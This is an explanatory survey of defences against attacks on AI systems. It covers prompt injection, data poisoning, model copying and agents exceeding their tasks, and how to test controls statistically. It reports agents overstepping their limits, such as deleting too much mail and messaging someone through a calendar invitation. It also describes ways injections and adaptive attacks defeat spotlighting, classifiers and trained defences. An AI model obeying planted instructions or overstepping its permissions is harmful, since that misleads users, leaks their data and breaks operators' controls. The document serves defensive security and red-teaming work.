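# Engineering controls against attacks on AI systems: input handling, execution limits, training-data controls and query monitoring

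## How AI systems are attacked and where controls can act

Engineering controls for AI systems are technical measures that prevent an attack, detect it or limit the damage it does. Many come from ordinary computer security, such as access rights, isolation and logging. Others address a weakness that machine-learning models have and conventional programs lack. A model's behaviour depends statistically on its training data and its input, so anyone who can shape either one has some influence over that behaviour. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning.

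The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists four things an attacker may control: part of the training data, the queries sent to the model, the outside resources the model reads, and the model's own parameters. A draft new edition (Hamin, 2026) still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agents, which are language models connected to tools so that their output causes actions. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

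### The parts of a system, and one request through them

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. The resulting model is a file of numerical parameters. Often one company trains the model and another builds a product on it, so the people who run the product may know little about the data the model was trained on.

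The product adds more parts around the model. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and users send messages. A retrieval component may look up documents relevant to a question and supply them to the model (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Tools let the model search a mailbox, run code or fetch a web page, and a tool call is the model's request to use one. A layer of ordinary software, called the harness or scaffolding, assembles the model's input, passes on its tool calls and repeats the process. All of this runs in an environment with access to certain files and network addresses, and it produces logs.

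Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice, compare it with the order and write to the accounts team about any difference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break an agent's work into six steps, and the invoice request goes through them like this:

1. The harness places the system prompt and the employee's message in the context, the text from which the model works. This is a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one: the employee has fewer rights over the assistant than its developer has.
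2. The harness may add documents from a company knowledge base. Here too there is a trust boundary, because everyone who can edit the knowledge base can now put text in front of the model.
3. The model may write out some reasoning. Nothing new enters.
4. The model generates a tool call, a mailbox search for the supplier's name.
5. The harness forwards the call and the mail server runs it, with whatever rights the agent holds. This trust boundary is easy to overlook, since the call comes from the company's own assistant. But anything in the context may have influenced the call, and at this point text turns into action.
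6. The invoice comes back and joins the context. A stranger wrote it, so it crosses a trust boundary as well. The loop then returns to step 2 for the order lookup and again for the email.

The loop leaves out two other boundaries. The first is the employee's screen, where a browser may load links or images that the model put in its final answer. Microsoft (2025) lists this as one of the ways data can leak out. The second is training, when data from outside sources entered the model, long before the request. Users' logged conversations can also enter the model this way if the company later trains on them.

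How much trust each input deserves depends partly on who uses the system. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's message as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and the knowledge base and training data as partly trusted. This classification suits an assistant for employees but not a public chatbot, where the user may well be the attacker.

### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

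Conventional software can keep commands and data apart because the machine handles them differently. A language model has no such arrangement. The software cuts all of its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and computes from the whole sequence a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

The model appends one token, then repeats the calculation. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that "there is only ever 'next token'". The developer's rules, the employee's question and the stranger's invoice all enter the calculation in the same form, as tokens.

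*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses the simplest case in symbols. A developer joins a prompt p and some data d end to end and runs the model F on the result, F(p ‖ d). The operation ‖ doesn't record where p ends and d begins. If p tells a coding agent to read a bug report and fix the fault, d is the bug report, and anyone who can file a report can write into the model's input.

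Developers separate text from different sources with role tags, special markers that label each stretch as system prompt, user message, the model's own output or a tool result. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these roles carry different levels of privilege. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat a tool result as information rather than as instructions. Models are trained to follow this order, but the tags are themselves tokens in the stream, and following the order is only a learned tendency. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore rates delimiters and role labels as useful but not a hard security boundary.

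There is also a theoretical argument that better training alone cannot prevent every attack. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that perfect prevention is impossible when instructions and data share one vector space and nothing enforces their separation. The proof applies only under that condition and concerns what happens inside the model, so the harness can still block a call.

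### The main threats

**Direct prompt injection** comes from the user. For example, a customer might type a message into an airline's help chatbot to make it override the airline's rules and promise a forbidden refund. When the aim is to get around restrictions on what the model may produce, the attack is usually called a jailbreak.

In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker who never uses the system plants instructions in content that the model will read while doing a task for somebody else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is both the user and the victim. Microsoft points out that the instructions can be placed in any source the model reads, including emails, shared documents, tool results and images, and that a plain text file is enough. If an agent keeps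 notes between sessions, the effect can outlast the document. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to NIST, describes planted content that an agent saves to its memory and acts on long after the original input passed its checks.

Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security consequence, such as a data leak or an action the user did not intend. A change in the model's output is not necessarily harmful, because people give a model documents to influence what it writes.

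**Data poisoning** means planting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model on oil-futures prices from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices, and the company trains on them without noticing. Poisoning can also install a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears in the input. The attacker may need to control only a small part of the data to do this. Companies that download a finished model from a third party also risk getting a backdoor, since whoever made the model may have put one there.

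**Model copying** exploits the service's normal operation. In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's answers at scale, against the provider's terms, and trains another model on them. For example, a rival might open a few hundred accounts, send a long list of questions through them and keep the replies. Each query may be legitimate on its own, which makes the attack hard to spot. Developers also routinely use distillation to make small models from their own large ones. Model extraction is a related attack that uses specially crafted queries to reveal facts about the model's architecture or parameters. Stealing the parameter file directly requires no queries and is a matter of ordinary file security.

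**An agent exceeding its task** involves no attacker, and in two examples from Anthropic the agent uses only permissions it already has. In the first, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. In the second, an agent without access to email gets a message to someone by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

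There is no settled way to classify this last threat. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) treats it as a class of risk separate from attacks and backdoors, and mentions models that pursue the wrong objective. Researchers at Princeton replied, in *RFC AI Agent Security*, that an agent can be dangerous without having a wrong objective, because it may act differently each time it runs on the same input. Anthropic complained in March 2026 that existing security frameworks had no category for a failure in which nothing malfunctioned. In October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, gave an official definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies,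 controls or security measures. The calendar message probably fits this definition, but the deleted emails may not unless "implicit" is read very broadly.

### What a control can do, and where

A control can prevent an attack from taking hold, detect it under way, or limit what it achieves. Microsoft groups its defences against indirect injection this way. To prevent attacks, it marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. To detect them, it runs a classifier, a model that sorts inputs, outputs or actions into allowed and suspect. To limit the damage, it restricts what data the assistant can reach, blocks known routes for leaking data, and asks the user to approve certain actions.

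Microsoft draws a second, independent distinction between probabilistic controls, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic controls, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Marking text is probabilistic because the model may ignore the marks. A mail server that blocks messages to outside addresses is deterministic, but only against attacks that rely on sending such messages through it.

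Detecting an attack limits the harm only if someone or something acts on the alert. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, advises pairing each detector with a response decided in advance, such as blocking the request, slowing the account or calling in a person.

Four families of control act at different points in the system:

| Family | Where it acts | What it mainly does | Where it helps little |
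|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Where messages, documents and tool results enter the context | Prevents some injections, detects others | An agent that exceeds its task on harmless input |
| Execution limits | Between the model's output and the tools, and around the environment | Limits damage; rules out some actions altogether | Model copying; poisoning that alters only the answers |
| Training-data controls | Between data sources and the training run | Prevent and detect poisoning | Text that arrives after training |
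| Query monitoring | At the service's interface and in its logs | Detects copying and repeated probing | An injection that works at the first try |

Only execution limits still apply once an injection has succeeded, and they apply equally when there was no attacker. Anthropic notes that the same injection can succeed against two systems containing the same model with very different consequences if one runs in a tight sandbox (an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach) and the other holds a store of passwords. Execution limits do not stop a rival from quietly collecting the answers a company's model gives.

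### How to tell whether a control works

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on what counts as the goal. If an injected model issues a call to send a file and the sandbox blocks it, the attack succeeded if the goal was to make the model issue the call, but not if the goal was to send the file. The rate also depends on the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 2 per cent per attempt, an attacker with fifty tries has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

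A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. A stricter threshold usually lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. Since attacks are rare in most systems, even a low false positive rate can produce more alerts than staff can handle. For example, if a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent catches 90 attacks. It also blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, a question that Marshall and colleagues included in their 2019 checklist for security reviews.

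All these figures also depend on who chose the attacks. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows the defence watches how it responds and revises the attempt. A filter that blocks one well-known phrase will score perfectly on a static test made up of that phrase, but will fail as soon as an attacker rewords it. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are good for checking that an old fault has not come back, but they are weak evidence that a defence will hold against a determined attacker. Vassilev and colleagues therefore ask researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. Many skip this step because it takes time. Wang and colleagues note that evaluations of defences against prompt injection still rely mainly on hand-written attack templates, although attackers can now generate their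 attempts automatically.

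## Choosing a control for a threat that testing has confirmed

Published lists contain dozens of possible attacks on AI systems, and no company can defend equally well against all of them. One way to choose is to start from validated threats, meaning attacks that a team has reproduced on its own system or that have already happened to it. The team then looks for a control that takes away something the attack needs. The procedure has seven steps:

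1. List what must be protected.
2. State who the attacker is, and what they can write to, query and observe.
3. Reproduce the attack and count how often it succeeds.
4. Find a condition without which it fails.
5. Choose a control that removes that condition.
6. Retest with the control in place.
7. Record the remaining risk and who owns it.

### From a list of assets to a control

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start with assets rather than attacks. Besides files and passwords, the assets include the integrity of an agent's actions and users' trust in its answers. It also advises teams to write down what the system must never do, and to map the system as it actually runs, because design documents tend to simplify it.

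NIST's taxonomy describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The practical question is who can write to each source that the model reads. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, treats the model itself as a potential attacker. On this view, a model that reads strangers' text should have no access to anything the company would refuse those strangers. What the attacker can observe also matters. nccdavid describes a service that returns only one of two verdicts but still leaks its hidden instructions to someone who asks enough yes-or-no questions.

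Before reproducing an attack, a team can check how much evidence there is for the technique in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. Even a realized technique may fail against an assistant that lacks a tool the attack needs, so the grade can't replace a test. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes playbooks for running such tests. The first ones cover prompt injection against company chatbots, and their code lets the tester swap in a different model.

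The fourth step narrows the choice most. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* lists three conditions that must all hold for an agent to leak data: attacker-controlled text reaches the model, the model or a connected agent can reach sensitive data, and one of them can send data out to the attacker. If a company worries only about leaks and its system has no way to send anything to an attacker, OWASP considers the threat theoretical and says the company need not treat it. But the same guide notes that a link to an image on the attacker's server can carry data out in its address. A team will therefore learn more by removing the mail tool and rerunning the attack than by checking that the tool list has no mail tool.

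An attack often depends on several conditions, and removing any one of them would stop it. The choice then depends on which condition users will miss least and whether ordinary software can enforce its removal without relying on the model. Microsoft prefers controls designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes misunderstand what it reads, such as narrow tool permissions and lists of allowed destinations.

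Some risk will remain, which Microsoft regards as normal in systems whose output varies from run to run. OWASP recommends recording this risk in a risk register with a named owner, and checking how the supplier handles any part it is responsible for. The team also needs to record which version of the system it tested. Changing the model, prompt, tools or a threshold can invalidate the evidence, so the team should keep the attack as a regression test.

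The published procedures differ from these seven steps mainly in how they treat reproduction. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* goes from misuse scenarios to mitigations without a reproduction step. OWASP decides which threats apply largely by asking about the design, for example who trains the model and whether untrusted text enters the prompt, though it also recommends trying out controls in a simulated environment. NIST's recent drafts cover measurement, so they are most useful for the retest. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft practices for testing language models and agents. A later draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method organisations can use to build tests for their own systems.

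### What reproduction adds, and when to act without it

Reproducing an attack keeps a team from spending money on threats that don't apply. OWASP's guide mentions many cases of protection against threats that "effectively don't matter", such as the reconstruction of training data that was never sensitive. Reproducing the attack also gives the team a success rate to compare with the rate in the retest, and lets them experiment to find the condition the attack needs to succeed.

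Neither expert opinion nor incident counts can confirm a threat, and the two can disagree sharply. For the 2026 edition of its Top 10 list of risks in language-model applications, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' judgement with thousands of recorded incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list by incident count alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams already work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the experts overrated the danger. A company can at least test whether the attack works on its own system, though the test won't show whether anyone will try it, which depends on what an attacker would gain.

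The argument against waiting for a reproduction is that some threats are too severe or too hard to test. Reproducing the poisoning of a very large training run, for example, is expensive. Testers may also fail to reproduce an attack only because they lacked skill or gave up early. Microsoft notes that a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. It therefore objects to the common practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, because a small likelihood makes a disaster look acceptable. Microsoft ranks threats by impact and uses likelihood to choose the kind of response, with automated controls for frequent failures and perhaps human review for rare ones. OWASP keeps the conventional approach of setting priorities by both likelihood and impact.

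Microsoft's position seems better for severe harms, at least where the control is cheap. If an assistant never needs to delete backups, a company can remove its permission to do so without waiting for a demonstration of the attack. A control that is expensive or disrupts people's work needs better evidence, so reproducing the attack first is worth the effort.

### How many attempts are enough

One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, but no number of failures can show that it is impossible. They can only put an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

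(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the true rate were above the bound, the testers would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended using the rule when n is above 30, for surgeons who report operations without complications. Fifty failed attempts give a bound of about 6 per cent, 300 about 1 per cent and 3,000 about 0.1 per cent.

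A bound of 1 per cent gives little assurance against an attacker who can try hundreds of times, and the number of tests soon becomes impractical for much lower bounds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 to the same standard takes almost 300,000 clean tests, and concludes that the case for safety from harms this rare has to rest on other evidence.

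How many tests to run also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. Running n tests without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely at first, and releasing an unsafe system would be a hundred times as harmful as delaying a safe one. The odds must then fall to 1:100, which takes 915 tests without a failure if p is 1 per cent and 9,204 if p is 0.1 per cent.

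These calculations assume independent attempts, and repeated runs of one attack are usually not independent. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, ran each attack three times, and some attacks succeeded every time while others varied. Suppose, then, that 300 attempts consist of ten planted messages run 30 times each. If the outcome depends entirely on the message, the team has ten observations, and ten failures give a bound of about 26 per cent. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective sample size:

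n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how strongly runs of the same scenario agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 runs give about as much information as 77 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 4 per cent.

Kaur warns that putting n_eff into the formula gives only a rough figure, and recommends a statistical model that includes the grouping. When no attack succeeds, the results contain no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the team has to use a value from earlier runs in which some attacks succeeded. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to correct the usual error bars for grouped questions, which tripled them on one reading test. With no successes, however, the formula gives an error of zero. In simulations in *Position* (2025), a paper on small test sets, only a Bayesian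 model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width across different sample sizes. For most teams the simplest remedy is to write more scenarios and run each fewer times.

Kaur counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. To get a second trial, someone has to start from scratch.

Finally, the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, which need different error bars. For attacks, the two may differ greatly in performance, because attackers don't draw their messages at random from the testers' collection.

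### A worked example: the mail assistant

The company and numbers in this example are invented. The company's assistant reads incoming mail, searches shared files and sends mail. The company wants to prevent file leaks, and the attacker is anyone who can email an employee. Testers set up a copy of the system with dummy files, plant a message in an inbox and ask the assistant to summarise the day's mail. In 17 of 50 runs (34 per cent), the assistant sends a file to the testers' outside address.

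The testers then remove one condition at a time. The attack fails if the assistant can't read outside mail, if it can't search files, or if it can't send mail to outside addresses. The company bought the assistant to read customers' mail and find files, so it has to keep those two abilities. But the assistant rarely needs to write to a stranger. The company considers four controls.

**A text filter** scans incoming mail for planted instructions. It cuts successful attacks to 3 in 50, but at that rate an attacker who sends twenty messages still has about a 71 per cent chance of getting a file, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can also reword the message until the filter misses it. nccdavid considers such probabilistic checks useful extras but inadequate as the main defence.

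**Human approval** would require an employee to confirm every outgoing message. It could stop all 17 leaks if people checked the address and the attachment each time. But with 200 messages a day to approve, many people will soon approve them without looking. Microsoft lists this overhead among the drawbacks of threat modelling and suggests reserving approval for high-risk or irreversible actions.

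**Log monitoring** raises an alert when the assistant sends a file to a new address, but by then the file has gone. OWASP notes that follow-up responses such as an investigation help most when an attack unfolds over time, and this attack takes only one email. The company could still use the log to find out what leaked and to whom.

**A limit on recipients** makes the mail server reject anything the assistant sends outside the company, unless the address belongs to a supplier in the accounts system. This removes the condition the attack depends on, whatever the planted message says, as long as the server also checks the CC and BCC fields and the assistant can't edit the supplier list. The drawback is that someone has to approve each new supplier's address.

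The company chooses the recipient limit, uses human approval only for new addresses and keeps the log. The testers first check the limit without the model, by calling the mail tool directly with an unlisted address in every recipient field. The server rejects each message. They then write 300 different planted messages and run each one once. In 96 runs the assistant tries to send a file outside, and the server blocks every attempt. The attack therefore succeeds in 0 of 300 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on its success rate.

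Those 96 blocked attempts show that the planted messages still work on the model and that the limit is what stops the leak. If the assistant had made no attempts, the testers could not have told whether the limit worked or the attack had stopped working, perhaps because the supplier had updated the model. Kaur similarly argues that any test that finds no fault is weak evidence until the testers have shown that their method finds the fault in a system known to have it.

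Checking the server directly gives stronger evidence about the mail route than the 300 runs do, because a rule that rejects every unlisted address will also reject those the runs did not try. The runs are more useful for finding routes nobody thought of, such as a link that the employee's browser loads, so the testers have to watch for data arriving by any route. The true bound is probably somewhat above 1 per cent, because messages from one small group of testers resemble each other.

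An attacker could still receive a file by taking over a supplier's mailbox or reading a colleague's automatically forwarded mail. The head of IT signs off on both risks. The assistant also still follows planted instructions in about a third of runs, so its summaries may mislead people even when nothing leaks. The head of the accounts team, whose staff rely on the summaries, takes responsibility for that risk.

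The same reasoning applies to the other threats. The table shows one hypothetical case of each.

| Threat | Necessary condition | Control | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted message makes an assistant mail out a file | The assistant can send mail to an address the attacker reads | Recipient limit on the mail server | Plant varied messages; count files that get out by any route | Hijacked supplier accounts; misleading summaries |
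| A customer talks a chatbot into a forbidden refund | The chatbot can issue refunds with no other check | Refund rules in the payment software | Request forbidden refunds; count payments made | The chatbot may still promise a refund |
| An outsider alters a data source before training | The training run accepts files that changed after review | Compare each file with a record of the reviewed version | Alter a file in a test copy; see whether the run rejects it | Data that was already bad at review |
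| A rival copies a model through its answers | The rival can collect a very large number of answers | Query limits per account and across linked accounts | Simulate collection from several accounts; count answers obtained | Slow collection through accounts that look unrelated |
| An agent misreads a request and deletes too much mail | The agent can delete mail permanently | Deletion only moves mail to a recoverable folder | Give ambiguous requests; try to restore everything | Mail stays missing until somebody notices |

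## Checking and marking untrusted input

The text filter that the invented company tried on its mail assistant cut leaks from 17 in 50 runs to 3 in 50. A harness can apply several other checks to outside text before the model acts on it. Suppose a stranger emails the assistant a PDF invoice containing a sentence that tells the assistant to send a file elsewhere. Size limits, character cleaning and source labels are ordinary software and treat that sentence the same way every time. Marks around the text, repeated requests, injection classifiers and special training depend on how a model responds to words, and nearly all published measurements cover these four methods.

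### Limits, cleaning and labels

The harness first checks that a file belongs to an accepted type, that its contents match that type and that its length is reasonable, and it rejects any file that fails. If the task needs only a few facts, the harness can pass on only fields in a fixed format, such as an amount, a date and an order number. A field that accepts only digits can hold a false amount but not an instruction, so this is the strongest input check wherever it fits. An assistant that has to summarise letters can't use it, and a planted sentence of twenty words will pass any practical size limit. Size limits do help against attacks that bury the planted text in a mass of other material, such as logs or retrieved documents, a method that appears in ten of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected.

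Next, the harness extracts and cleans the text. Normalising replaces variant forms of a character, such as full-width letters, with one standard form, so that a filter can match a word written in any of those forms. The harness also removes zero-width characters and hidden text, such as white print on a white page, to give the model the same text a person would see.

Cleaning can damage legitimate documents. NFKC, a widely used Unicode standard for normalising text, turns 10² into 102, which matters on an invoice, and stripping invisible characters damages Persian spelling, which needs one between some letters. One way to avoid this is to use the normalised copy only for filtering. Cleaning also doesn't remove instructions planted in ordinary visible text or in an encoding such as Base64, which looks like random letters but can often be read by language models. Wang and colleagues count three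 papers that rely on encodings and three that hide instructions in images.

The harness then labels the text with its source, such as "outside email" and the sender's address. The label doesn't change the text, but other software can use it later, for example to refuse a payment to an account number that appeared only in outside email. Designs that separate instructions from data depend on these labels.

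However, labels can be wrong. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that labelling schemes generally trust whatever the user types, so if someone tricks an employee into pasting a stranger's text into the chat, that text gets a trusted label. They also mention a system that treats text as trusted when a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled text as untrusted is safer, although it will block some legitimate work.

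### Marking the text and repeating the request

The harness now puts the invoice into the context. Spotlighting marks the outside text and tells the model to treat marked text as information, not as instructions. The marks can be a delimiter at each end, a special character between all the words, or an encoding of the whole passage. Delimiters are the easiest to defeat, because an attacker who guesses the closing one can write it into the invoice, and whatever follows will seem to be outside the marked area. Using a new random delimiter for each request makes guessing much harder. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes spotlighting as marking the trusted text instead, which serves the same purpose of showing the model which text has authority.

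Sandwiching repeats the employee's request after the outside text. Models tend to favour recent instructions, so they may follow a planted instruction over a request made thousands of tokens earlier. Wang and colleagues explain this as a competition for attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier token gets when the model computes the next one. Planted text can shift weight away from the system prompt, and repeating the request shifts some of it back.

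But an attacker does not have to contradict the user's request. In one successful attack on sandwiching that Nasr and colleagues found, the planted text presented the harmful action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request then only gives the model another reason to take that step.

Marking outside text also causes trouble when the user wants the agent to follow that text, as when a programmer asks it to install a program by following its instruction file. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of such tasks, and found that many defences look effective on older benchmarks because they suppress outside text, which the agent rarely needs in those tests.

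### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier receives the outside text, often without the rest of the conversation, and scores how likely the text is to contain a planted instruction. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the harness can block the text, remove a passage or warn the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes using warnings: when a web page, file or tool output looks suspicious, the software adds a warning to the model's context before passing the text on.

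Classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues attacked are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they learn what past attacks looked like. One message that got past a detector read like an office notice about a new policy requiring anyone who moved a meeting to also delete a temporary file. The message looks suspicious only to a reader who knows that the policy doesn't exist. A threshold strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of real office mail.

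Another kind of detector tests what the text does to a model. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the outside text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent with the user's request, then again with a request to summarise instead. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the user's request can't have caused them, so MELON flags the text. MELON works less well against attackers who know about the second run, because they can write text that triggers the tool call only in the first.

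A detector with a good benchmark score can still have serious gaps. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On a different set it missed 69 per cent of attacks, and after a trivial change aimed at the detector it missed all of them.

### Training the model to rank instructions

The last check takes place inside the model. Developers train the model to prioritize instructions according to the role they come from. They show it examples in which a document contains a planted instruction, and reward answers that continue the user's task. Such a document still reaches the model unchanged, but the model becomes less likely to follow the planted instruction.

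The training examples can't cover every attack. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence of this type, most of the successful attacks imitated a system prompt, so that the planted instruction seemed to come from a source with more authority. They compare the problem with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks failed as soon as the attacks changed. Those models became truly robust only when researchers generated new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

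Early results for ranking were poor even against known attacks, though newer models do far better. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which known attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, scored 0.68 and 0.75, where 1 is complete success.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025, researchers had reported attack success rates near zero for many published defences, mostly from static tests. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve of these defences and adapted their attacks to each. The attacks all repeat the same steps: propose some texts, score how close each comes to the goal, and use the best to produce the next batch.

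The team ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. The second used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most successful texts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The team allowed the attacker plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

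AgentDojo is a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both.

| Defence | Method | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
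| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
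| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

These numbers are not a ranking of the defences, because the team generally tested each one the way its designers had. People were also still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants between them broke every scenario.

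The study shows that these defences can be broken, but not how hard that would be for a real attacker. In the search attack on classifiers, the attacker saw the classifier's confidence score after every try. An attacker who emails a malicious invoice gets no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a strong attacker, following the convention in security research that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

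All twelve defences date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since. The study's general lesson about testing has held up better than its percentages. Anthropic now cites the study in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, as a reason not to rely on static tests.

### Repeated attempts

When a model resists most attacks on the first try, the risk depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, show how reliable this formula is.

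Anthropic reported tests by Gray Swan, a security company, which used attacks from a public competition that had worked on several models. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, gives the success rates as 4.7 per cent at one attempt, 33.6 per cent at ten and 63.0 per cent at one hundred. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts:

1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38 per cent

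1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99 per cent

The prediction is a little too high for ten attempts and far too high for a hundred. The most likely reason is that p varies from case to case, which the formula ignores by using the average. An attacker soon succeeds in an easy case but gains little from retrying a hard one.

A simple model with two kinds of case fits the data surprisingly well. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37 per cent of cases, and succeed 7.5 per cent of the time in the other 63 per cent. The average over all cases is then 4.7 per cent. The chance of success within k attempts is

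0.63 × [1 − (1 − 0.075)^k]

which gives 34 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for a hundred. The two values in the model come from the measured rates at one and one hundred attempts, so only the figure for ten attempts is a real check. It differs from the measurement by less than half a percentage point.

This doesn't prove that 37 per cent of cases are safe. Attacks on them may succeed too rarely to show up in a hundred attempts, or the cases may be hard only for the attacks in Gray Swan's collection. An adaptive attacker also learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. A company therefore can't work out its long-term risk from a single-attempt success rate. It has to test with about as many attempts as an attacker could make, and record both the average success rate and the scenarios in which attacks succeed.

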